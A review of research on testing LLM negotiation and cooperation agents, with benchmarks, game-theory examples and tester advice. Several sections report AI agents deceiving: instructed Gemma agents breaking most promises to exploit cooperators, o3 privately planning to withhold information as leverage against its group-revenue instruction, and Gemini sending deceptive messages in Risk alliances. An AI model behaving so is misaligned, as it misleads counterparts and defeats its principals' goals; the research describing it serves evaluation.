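Thompson and Hastie distinguished two errors that appeared unrelated. In the fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes the other side cares about each issue as much as it does, so no trade seems possible. In the incompatibility error, a negotiator assumes the two sides are opposed on an issue where they agree. The landlord makes the first error if it thinks the tenant minds a long lease as much as the landlord wants one, and the second if it thinks the tenant wants to start in May.

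The audit's results fit this distinction. Inverting the reader's priorities greatly affected whether it identified the top priority, but hardly affected whether it recognised the compatible issue (34.1% with matching priorities and 35.3% with inverted ones). A landlord that assumed the tenant shared its preference for July would have been right. Agents that learn to stop projecting their priorities may therefore still miss shared preferences, so a tester should measure the two errors separately.

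In *Negotiation Performance* (2011), a review for the US Army, Foldes, Cullen and colleagues describe two ways wrong beliefs can survive a conversation. Negotiators may ask only questions that can confirm what they already think, or they may misinterpret the information they get. As an example of misinterpretation, Bazerman describes a 1990 experiment in which Americans judged a proposal for arms reduction. When they thought it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% said it strongly favoured the Soviet Union, but when they thought it came from President Reagan, only 27% said it favoured the Soviet Union. A tester can check for the same bias by attributing an identical offer to either the counterpart or a neutral mediator.

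A wrong belief at the start need not ruin a negotiation. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie conclude that the outcome depends on whether negotiators can disprove the belief early. In their experiments, most learning took place in the first few minutes, and people who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A test should therefore measure what agents believe after a few turns as well as at the end.

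Taking part in a negotiation may make shared interests harder to see. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral human observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. Li and colleagues found no such advantage for an outside reader, which recognised the compatible issue 35.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% from a negotiator's position. But unlike the human observers, this reader wasn't neutral, because it had a stake of its own.

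### TERMS-Bench and the counterpart's hidden type

The audit measured understanding after the negotiation. Another approach is to give the agent better information during the negotiation and see whether the result improves. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, which does this with a simulated counterpart.

The agent is either the buyer or the seller and negotiates a single price. The counterpart has a hidden type, which consists of its reservation value, its urgency to reach a deal, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A partly random formula determines each price the counterpart offers and whether it accepts or leaves, based on its type and the agent's recent behaviour. A language model then writes the counterpart's messages but can't change these decisions. The evaluator knows both the type and the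 formula, and every tested model plays the same 1,800 games.

This test measures one agent's share of a single price, not joint gain. A high score shows that an agent served its own principal well, but doesn't show whether it can find trades or shared preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest games with several issues as a next step.

Agreement rates are also a poor guide to an agent's own share. In games where a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models agreed at least 95% of the time, but their average share of the surplus, counting failed talks as zero, ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, while Claude agreed in 99.3% of games. The remaining model, the much older GPT-4o-mini, got 19% of the surplus. A simple script that gave up 30% of its remaining room for concession with each offer got 39%.

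To find the cause of a shortfall, the researchers compare four results:

- the agent's ordinary result, when it has to work out the counterpart's type from its prices and messages
- its result when it also receives the exact probabilities of each type, calculated from the evidence so far
- its result when it receives the counterpart's actual type
- the result of a reference strategy that a program calculates for this simulated counterpart

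The gap between the first and second results is due to inference. The gap between the second and third is due to the uncertainty that remains even after perfect inference. The gap between the third and fourth is due to control, meaning how well the agent acts once it knows the type. For example, if the four results were 50, 55, 70 and 80, the total shortfall would be 30, with 5 due to inference, 15 to uncertainty and 10 to control.

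| Model | Inference | Remaining uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The percentages in each row add up to that model's total shortfall. A negative number means performance fell at that step instead of rising. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the calculated probabilities, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy once it knew the type, which is possible because the program that calculates the strategy uses approximations.

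GPT-4o-mini's losses came mostly from control. Better information about its counterparts would hardly have helped, because it gained little even when it knew their type. The three stronger models lost most from uncertainty, which they could reduce only by getting more evidence from the counterpart, for example by asking better questions or making offers that test its limits.

The inference figure is harder to interpret, because an agent may gain nothing from the probabilities either when its own beliefs were already good or when it ignored them. The researchers therefore also asked the agents at every round what they believed about the counterpart. Over ten rounds, the leading models' beliefs didn't become more accurate, and some got worse. The agents had particular trouble judging the counterpart's stance. Part of the decline could come from easier counterparts reaching agreement early and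 dropping out of the average, but the result still contrasts sharply with Thompson and Hastie's experiments, in which people learned within minutes.

Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee a good result either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs overall but captured only 60% of the surplus, and eight other models captured more. All 13 models captured less when the tone of the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its stance than when the messages revealed little. The difference ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points, and for four models it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour erratic.

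### Comparing agents with rational bargainers

The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures joint gain. A buyer and a seller negotiate the quantity of goods and the total payment. The quantity determines how much they gain together, and the payment divides that gain between them. The buyer knows whether demand is likely to be high or low, while the seller knows only that each is equally likely. Both know everything else, including each other's payoff formulas.

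The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and the other's behavior, and updates those beliefs consistently from the other's offers. When the seller opens, for example, it makes an offer that a buyer with high demand accepts and a buyer with low demand counters. The buyer's response reveals its type, and the two agree by the second round.

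The agents in the study, all playing against copies of themselves in the main experiment, fell 4.6 percentage points short of the full gains before any cost of delay. The shortfall came from three sources:

- 2.9 points from deals with poor terms that were still profitable for both sides
- 1.1 points from failed negotiations
- 0.6 points from deals that lost money for at least one side

Loss-making deals came almost entirely from the weakest models, even though every agent had instructions to refuse them. The three weakest models made such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle three in 0.6%, and the strongest three in none. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such a deal 36.2% of the time. In most of these deals, the buyer overestimated its revenue, so a program that checks profits before the agents sign would prevent them.

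The agents lost much more through delay. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the expected demand of the two types of buyer. That is a sensible guess, but it does less to reveal the buyer's type than the benchmark's opening offer. The agents then spent extra rounds finding terms that suited both. The strongest models took the longest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest. But before subtracting the cost of delay, they achieved 98.9% of the gains, compared with 91.0% for the weakest.

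How much this delay matters depends on how much value a deal loses with each extra round. In the experiment, each extra round reduced a deal's value to a party by 10% to 60%, depending on the party and the setting. The study uses these reductions as a stress test, since a round between language models takes seconds. If a principal loses almost nothing by waiting, the extra rounds are a reasonable way to find a better deal.

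The supply-chain agents lost less than 5% of the joint value before the cost of delay, while the agents in the audit lost 20.5%. One likely reason is that the supply-chain agents knew each other's payoff formulas and could calculate a good quantity, whereas the agents in the audit had to discover their counterpart's priorities through conversation. The studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. A tester can check this explanation by running the same game with and without showing agents their counterpart's table of points.

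### Four checks for a disappointing result

When a pair of agents does badly in a game like the rental, the tester can check, in order, whether they disclosed their preferences, whether each understood what the other disclosed, whether they used that information, and whether they closed the deal too soon.

The TERMS-Bench comparison, adapted to joint gain, gives a preliminary answer to the first three. The tester runs the game three ways, and the gain from each addition suggests where value was lost. The figures here are invented.

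| Version of the game | Average share of the available surplus | Missing value this explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 55% | |
| Each agent also gets an accurate summary of what its counterpart has revealed so far | 60% | 5 points that the agents failed to understand |
| Each agent also gets its counterpart's table of points | 85% | 25 points that they failed to disclose |
| Best available deal | 100% | 15 points that they failed to use |

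In this example, most of the loss comes from information that never entered the conversation. The split is only approximate. If an agent ignores the summary, misunderstanding will look unimportant even when it isn't. An agent that knows its counterpart's table may also demand more, because it can see how much the counterpart could give up. The tester should therefore confirm the result in the transcripts.

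For each issue, the tester records whether each side revealed which option it wanted and how much it cared. Both statements and offers count, since a tenant who concedes on the lease before the repairs has revealed something about its priorities. If the information is missing, the agent may have hidden it or simply not mentioned it.

People often hide information for fear that the other side will exploit it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred for a project. Before the auction that set the price, 42% of bidders recommended that location, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterward. A tester can check whether agents are holding back for a similar reason by fixing the rent in advance and seeing whether they become more open about the other issues.

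An agent can also learn about priorities that its counterpart doesn't state. Bazerman recommends making several offers at once that are equally good for oneself. In the rental, the landlord scores 70 points from each of these:

- middle rent, three years, full repairs and a July start
- high rent, two years, full repairs and a July start
- high rent, two years, no repairs and a May start

The landlord's three offers are worth 70, 55 and 5 points to the tenant. If the tenant is mildly unhappy with the second and flatly rejects the third, the landlord learns that repairs or the start date must matter a lot to the tenant. If no agent ever asks a question or tries an offer like this, the agents are failing to search for better deals as well as failing to disclose their preferences.

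To check whether the agents understood each other's priorities, the tester can freeze the transcript after two turns, after five and at the end, and ask each agent how many points it thinks every issue is worth to its counterpart. Asking only for the top priority wouldn't work in the rental, because each side has two issues tied at 40 points. The tester should then give different tables to at least two outside reader models, to see how much of an apparently correct answer is projected from the reader's own table. The tester should also ask about the start date separately, since an agent can understand the other side's priorities and still miss a shared preference.

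**Were the beliefs used?** The tester compares the agent's next offer with its stated beliefs. Suppose the landlord says that the tenant cares a lot about repairs and little about the lease, but keeps proposing some repairs and a two-year lease. The landlord has understood the tenant but not acted on that understanding. A program can calculate the best offer that fits the agent's own beliefs and measure how far the actual offer falls short. Thompson and Hrebec note that people, too, sometimes settle for a worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible.

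Agents may leave value unclaimed because they close a deal too soon, for example in the third of ten rounds without discussing the start date. The tester can check for this by letting the agents keep talking after they agree, with the original deal staying in force unless both prefer a new one. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure for people in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

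*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tested revisions to deals that people had already negotiated for the sale of a web domain. After 75 pairs had reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised version. Both sides accepted in 86.7% of pairs. The proposals mainly added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer, and all but two kept the price the same. The experiment did not assign points to the terms, so acceptance shows that people preferred the new terms or saw no harm in them, but it does not measure how much value they gained.

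Reopening a deal works less well when the parties have to look for improvements themselves. In an earlier study that the paper describes, 163 pairs reached an inefficient agreement through an online negotiation system. Only 52 continued to the post-settlement phase, and 21 improved their deal. So if two agents reopen a deal and don't improve it, a better one may still exist.

People and agents may improve a reopened deal either because they stopped too early the first time or because they speak more openly once they have a deal to fall back on. To find out which, the tester can run another version in which nobody may accept an offer before the sixth round. If the extra time alone produces better deals, the agents had been closing too soon. If only the reopened deals improve, the security of having an agreement probably made the agents more willing to disclose what they wanted.

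## Testing whether talk, repetition or contracts produce cooperation

In the rental negotiation, an accepted offer binds both sides. But the landlord and the tenant may also make promises that nobody enforces, such as a promise to look after the flat during the lease. To find out what makes agents keep such promises, a tester can change one thing at a time by letting the agents talk first, repeating the game, or letting them agree on penalties.

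### When a promise is believable

Standard theory predicts that talk won't help in a single round of the game about looking after the flat. Each side gets 3 points if both take care of the flat and 1 if both neglect it. If only one side neglects it, that side gets 4 and the other gets 0. A tenant who has promised to take care of the flat therefore still does better by neglecting it. The promise also carries no information. If the landlord takes care of the flat, an honest tenant gains 3 points (3 instead of 0) and so does a dishonest one (4 instead of 1), so both have the same reason to promise.

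A small change in the payoffs can make the promise believable. Suppose that a side that neglects the flat while the other takes care of it earns 2 points instead of 4, perhaps because the neighbours complain. A tenant who expects the landlord to take care of the flat now does best by doing the same. Both still need reassurance, because a side that takes care of the flat alone gets nothing, but a short conversation can provide it.

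Talk can also convey facts, and how much it conveys depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both sides always want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium in which the informed side reveals everything. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs they would get if the messages were meaningless.

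Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed communication between two sides whose interests partly align. In their model, one side knows a number and sends a message about it, and the other then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the informed side reveals only the range in which the number lies. In the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better on average when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

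Suppose the tenant knows how much repair work the flat needs, and the landlord knows only that every amount from $0 to $1,000 is equally likely. The landlord wants to spend exactly what is needed, while the tenant always wants $100 more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount it prefers. If the landlord believed exact figures, the tenant would add $100 to each. But the tenant can honestly report whether the need is below or above $300. The landlord then spends the midpoint of that range, either $150 or $650. A tenant who needs exactly $300 wants $400, which is equally far from both amounts. Anyone who needs less prefers $150, and anyone who needs more prefers $650, so the tenant has no reason to lie. If the tenant wanted only $20 extra, it could credibly report which of five ranges the need falls in. If it wanted $250 extra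 or more, the landlord would learn nothing from the report.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk is sometimes credible but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* describes an experiment with people whose results broadly fit the theory. Talk was more effective than letting players observe each other's previous actions in games where messages ought to be credible, and less effective in games where they ought not to be.

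Before running a test in which agents can talk, the tester should work out whether an agent would benefit from keeping its promise. If so, cooperation after talk may show only that the agents coordinated well. Otherwise, the cooperation needs another explanation, such as honesty or concern for the counterpart.

### How much talk helps people

People cooperate much more after talking, even in dilemmas where they have no theoretical reason to. David Sally's meta-analysis *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), which covers experiments from 1958 to 1992, is a standard source for this finding. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis found a large average effect of about one standard deviation. The effect was much stronger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages, so the average may be a poor benchmark for agents that exchange only text.

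*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews some of the reasons why talk can increase cooperation. Group discussion leads people to commit to cooperating, and they tend to keep those commitments. Talk also helps people agree on what to do and repair an agreement after someone breaks it.

Talk can also help people bargain. In 2002, Kathleen Valley and colleagues reported that people who could talk before submitting sealed bids captured more of the gains from trade than the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem allows for rational traders. Many pairs did so by agreeing on a single price that both would name.

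### Talk in a resource game

The agents that Yao and colleagues studied have some reason to keep their word. Each agent has three private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points, and a budget for buying resources from a shared stock. The two agents send up to five messages each, then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the stock, both get nothing. An agent that expects its counterpart to order six units of stone has a good reason to leave those six alone, even if it would like a larger share.

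The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They varied the conflict between the agents' goals using the compatibility ratio, where 0.5 means the most conflict and 1.0 means none. One agent lost its memory after every round in half the games, and the projects changed from round to round in half. They also ran games in which the agents couldn't talk.

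| Compatibility ratio | Joint efficiency without talk | Joint efficiency with talk | Rounds within the stock, without talk | Rounds within the stock, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk more than tripled joint efficiency where conflict was highest, mostly by keeping the agents from ordering more than the stock. Rounds that exceed the stock score zero, so the average efficiency of the other rounds is the overall efficiency divided by their share of all rounds. At a ratio of 0.5, that average was about 83% without talk and 91% with it. Talk would probably help less in a game with a milder penalty for ordering too much.

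The no-talk sample includes only self-play, with 32 rounds for each combination of model, conflict level and memory condition, compared with 80 for self-play with talk. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Results also vary with the pairing. At a ratio of 0.5, Claude and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% efficiency together, compared with 63.7% for Claude and 68.2% for GPT-5 mini when each played a copy of itself.

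Even with talk, the agents missed a large part of the available value, although each model had solved every scenario alone. Yao and colleagues identify four kinds of failure:

- The agents sometimes lacked a shared history. Erasing one agent's memory after each round lowered the share of rounds with the best joint result by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Claude did slightly better without the memory.
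- They stuck to early allocations. After a round that worked but wasn't the best available, pairs with intact memories repeated the same allocation 40.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% when one agent had to start afresh.
- They split a resource equally in 12.5% of rounds. About half of these rounds missed the best joint result, so an equal split is a reason to look more closely rather than an error in itself.
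- They agreed on quantities and then ordered something else. Some agents forgot their own proposals and worked out a new plan from scratch. Others switched to an order that would earn them more, which is hard to distinguish from deliberate defection.

Memory helps agents learn from their mistakes but can also keep them in a mediocre arrangement. When the best joint plan favours one side, two agents could take turns getting the larger share, but they rarely did. The higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time.

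To see how much of the loss came from hidden information, the researchers ran 120 games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen could see each other's projects from the start.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that exceeded the stock | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Wasteful equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
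| Mediocre allocations repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Broken commitments | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Disclosing what each side wanted recovered a little over a quarter of the missing value. It made wasteful equal splits rarer, presumably because the agents could see how much value these would lose. But this pair of agents broke their commitments about as often as before and were twice as likely to repeat a mediocre allocation. In 12 further games where the agents also saw each other's rewards, they reached the best joint result in 64.6% of rounds. That is promising, but the sample is small.

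### Repeating the game

Repetition can give an agent a reason to keep a promise it would otherwise break. Suppose the landlord and the tenant each choose every month whether to look after the flat, and after each month the tenancy continues with probability δ. Both follow grim trigger, a strategy of looking after the flat until the other side neglects it, and then neglecting it for good.

If both always take care of the flat, each can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) points. A side that neglects it this month gets 4 points now but only 1 in each later month, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Taking care is at least as good when

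3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. If δ is 0.8, the tenancy lasts five months on average, and taking care is worth 15 points compared with 8 for neglect. If δ is 0.2, taking care is worth 3.75 and neglect 4.25, so the promise fails.

For any game of this kind, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when both defect. The same formula applies if the game is certain to continue but the agents value later points less, in which case δ is called the discount factor.

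The agents must not know which round is the last. If the landlord and the tenant know that the tenancy ends after month 12, neither has a reason to take care of the flat that month. Both will neglect it then whatever happens in month 11, so they have no reason to take care of it in month 11 either, and the same argument applies back to the first month.

Even when δ is high enough, two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Repetition makes cooperation possible, and talk may then help the agents settle on it. A tester should also include games in which δ is too low. An agent that cooperates as often when δ is 0.2 as when it is 0.8 may be generous, but it isn't responding to the prospect of future rounds. Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 didn't respond to changes in δ, although δ strongly affects how much people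 cooperate.

### Talk in repeated dilemmas

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether people would cooperate with an AI partner in such a game. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. The payoffs were 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 each if both cooperated, 17 each if both defected, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The threshold was therefore (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35, well below the actual continuation probability of 0.8.

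| Partner and chat | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single conversation before the game produced almost all of the effect on cooperation. GPT-5.2 cooperated on its first move in at least 89% of games in every condition, even without chat, so the conversation mainly changed what the people did. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection.

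People also seemed to use different strategies against the AI than against other people. With chat before every round, about 40% of those facing another person made choices that best matched tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Against the AI, nobody's choices best matched tit for tat, and the most common match was unconditional cooperation, at 40%. But these estimates are uncertain because tit for tat and unconditional cooperation lead to the same choices as long as the partner cooperates.

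The finding that people cooperated more with the AI than with other people is also uncertain. The gap in participants' own cooperation was of borderline statistical significance overall, and in the last three games it could be due to chance. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talk matters more with an AI or with a person. Participants might also have responded very differently to a model that opened by defecting.

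The effect of talk also depends on the agents' intentions. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Google's small Gemma 3 model different characters. A benevolent agent had instructions not to exploit others, a deceptive one to mislead them for its own benefit, and a neutral one just tried to maximise its payoff. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the program reversed 10% of choices at random, so no agent could be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

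Honest agents used messages to recover from these accidents. After both sides had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without them. In one game without messages, two neutral agents kept retaliating for each other's earlier moves and ended up defecting permanently. In a game with messages, one agent announced that it was defecting for a single round, and the pair soon returned to cooperation. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones.

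The researchers also measured how much a message reveals about the sender's next action. With two possible actions, the maximum is 1 bit. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried about 0.5 bits, while those from deceptive agents carried 0.02. Testers can use this measure to distinguish friendly messages from informative ones. A simple text classifier couldn't predict from the deceptive agents' private reasoning which promises they meant to keep.

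In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim can stop cooperating with a liar. This is harder in a four-agent game from the same study, where each agent either harvests apples for itself or cleans up pollution so that apples keep growing for everyone. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, it earned 3.76 per round without talk and 7.13 with it, while the earnings of each benevolent agent fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43% of the rounds in which deceptive agents harvested, they had promised to clean. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so a tester who looked only at the total would have recorded this exploitation as an improvement.

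Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that talk amplifies an agent's existing disposition. Their evidence comes from one small model with assigned characters, and some of the difference is unsurprising given the instruction to deceive. Still, the contrast between the two games suggests that a test of talk should include at least one dishonest counterpart and vary whether the other agents can exclude it.

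### Comparing repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested agent. In terms of the flat, they work as follows:

- With repetition, the same landlord and tenant meet again and can respond to what the other did before.
- With reputation, each meets a new partner every round but can see how that partner behaved towards others.
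- With mediation, each can let a third party choose for it. The mediator might announce that it will take care of the flat for both if both delegate, and neglect it for a side that delegates alone. Delegating then never earns a side less than choosing for itself.
- With a contract, the two agree on payments that depend on what they do. If anyone who neglects the flat must pay the other 2 points, neglecting it alone earns 2 instead of 4, and taking care of it alone earns 2 instead of 0. Taking care is now the better choice whatever the other side does.

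The researchers tested these in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the lower price earns a bonus. Six models played in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed and voted on the terms themselves. Repeated games continued with probability 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5 for the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma.

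The scores in the table are normalised so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's history and that of its past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
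| Reputation, with only the partner's history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between rational players, so the ranking reflects how well the models used them. Contracts probably did best because one good proposal was often enough. Once everyone had accepted it, each agent only had to see that cooperating now gave a higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. Mediation could work equally well, but the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator.

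Repetition and reputation require more of an agent, because it has to cooperate first and trust others to do the same. Several models defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so good reputations had little chance to form. With reputation, uncertainty about the other players appeared in the models' reasoning for 58% of decisions. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. The version of reputation with more information didn't produce more cooperation, though the difference between the two versions is small enough to be due to chance.

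The neighbouring scores for repetition, mediation and contracts have overlapping margins of error, so their order is tentative. Changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 had little effect on the results for repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. All these values are above the threshold for sustaining cooperation, so this doesn't show that future rounds had no effect on the models' choices.

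The high scores after selection reflect users switching to the models that earn the most. With a mechanism, the agents that cooperate under the right conditions do best and cooperation spreads, but without one, selection removes the few cooperative agents. However, the simulation contains only six models and doesn't allow for new ones designed to exploit the others.

As in bargaining, these averages can hide unequal results. In the flat game, a score of 0.5 could mean that half the pairs cooperated fully and half not at all, or that one side exploited the other in every pair. Contract payments can also raise an individual agent's score above 1, as they did for Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 1.14 without reasoning.

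Tewolde and colleagues didn't test free conversation, so their results don't show whether contracts work better than talk. A tester could find out with the flat example by running single rounds and repeated games, each with and without talk, and then adding the 2-point penalty to each version. If talk raises cooperation only in the repeated games, it probably helps the agents settle on a strategy that was already worthwhile. If it also raises cooperation in single rounds without a penalty, the agents are keeping promises even though they would score higher by breaking them.

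### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Several studies from 2025 found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. *CoopEval*'s results without a mechanism only partly fit this pattern. The newer models nearly always defected in single-round games, even those that answered without reasoning first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

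Those agents were told to maximise their own points, which in a single-round dilemma means defecting. GPT-4o's cooperation was therefore arguably a mistake. In its private reasoning, it sometimes identified the better action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A test in which cooperation conflicts with the instructions can't show whether an agent would cooperate when asked to.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes this conflict. Ten copies of a model each have tasks that require pieces of information held by the others. Agents can send a piece without penalty and keep their own copy, and each is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. An agent's best policy is to ask for the information it needs, answer every request and submit finished tasks immediately.

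To find out why groups fell short, the researchers automated one part of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, the agents mainly had to share; when it answered them all, the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows the number of tasks completed by five of the eight models as a share of what the best policy achieves.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
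|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the tasks, since it reached 95% when it didn't have to share anything. But it did badly whenever it had to send information, and 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such notes. When the sender received a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece it shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of what was possible.

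The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests, but unwillingness to share doesn't seem to fully explain the drop, since o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. The automatic requests may have given it more messages than it could handle, so a tester who uses this method should also check how performance changes with the number of requests.

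The o3 result doesn't establish a general rule. Across the eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was only 0.16, and eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the group, performed best. All eight date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

Evidence from newer models suggests the opposite. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents a shared message board without telling them to use it. Each agent's only objective was its own score. Among 13 models, those that did better alone tended to post more messages, though some capable models posted nothing. Only three models gained much from the exchange. Posting is a weaker sign of cooperation than giving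 something up, because agents in this setting lost little by sharing their findings.

More capable models also tend to do better when cooperation benefits them. GPT-4o had the lowest average score in *CoopEval* with repetition, mediation and contracts, and in the supply-chain negotiations the strongest models captured the most value before subtracting the cost of delay. Greater capability may therefore make agents better at pursuing whatever goal they think they have. If so, a tester should report results separately for games where cooperation lowers the agent's payoff, leaves it unchanged, or raises it.

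### Alliances that nobody enforces

Agents may also cooperate for a while with someone they intend to defeat. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) studies this with a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. They can negotiate privately, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but nothing forces them to keep an agreement. Since only one player can win, two allies can both improve their chances only at the expense of the other two.

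A typical language-model agent won 22.2% of its games. When the researchers barred it from negotiating, it won 12.3%. The other players could still negotiate with each other, so this shows the disadvantage of being left out rather than the value of talk to the whole group. An agent told to deal with only one opponent won 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance.

In games with one person and three AI agents, the people kept 65.4% of their agreements. A mix of models kept 70.2% in matched games without people, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, but judging by its private reasoning, it also sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations. An agent can keep a promise not to attack while lying about which regions it wants, so the share of promises it keeps isn't a complete measure of its honesty.

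People accepted opening proposals less often than Gemini did, and promised to send troops far less often than any of the agents, averaging 0.06 such promises per deal compared with 0.38 for the mix of models. They won 41.5% of their games, about the same share as Gemini and nearly twice that of the mix of models.

Telling agents to deceive others where necessary raised their win rate in this game from 22.2% to 32.7%, while the share of agreements they kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Their opponents were other language models, which usually accepted a deal without a counteroffer. Deception might work less well in longer relationships, or against opponents that remember earlier games. A tester can check this by starting each new game with every player able to see the others' records of kept and broken promises.

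## Comparing agents by model, instructions and training

An agent that cares about its counterpart doesn't always reach a better deal. In 2000, Carsten De Dreu, Laurie Weingart and Seungwoo Kwon combined the results of 28 studies of human negotiators. People who wanted a good result for both sides solved more problems together and reached higher joint outcomes than people who cared only about themselves, but mainly when they also had a reason not to yield. Dual concern theory explains this by noting that someone who cares about the other side can end a disagreement by giving in, unless they also have firm demands and so have to look for a deal that satisfies both sides.

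Suppose the landlord and the tenant in the rental each want the other to do well, but neither will take less than 65 points. Only two of the 81 deals give both at least that many, and each includes full repairs in exchange for a three-year lease. If both are content with 50 points, they can settle for a compromise on every issue.

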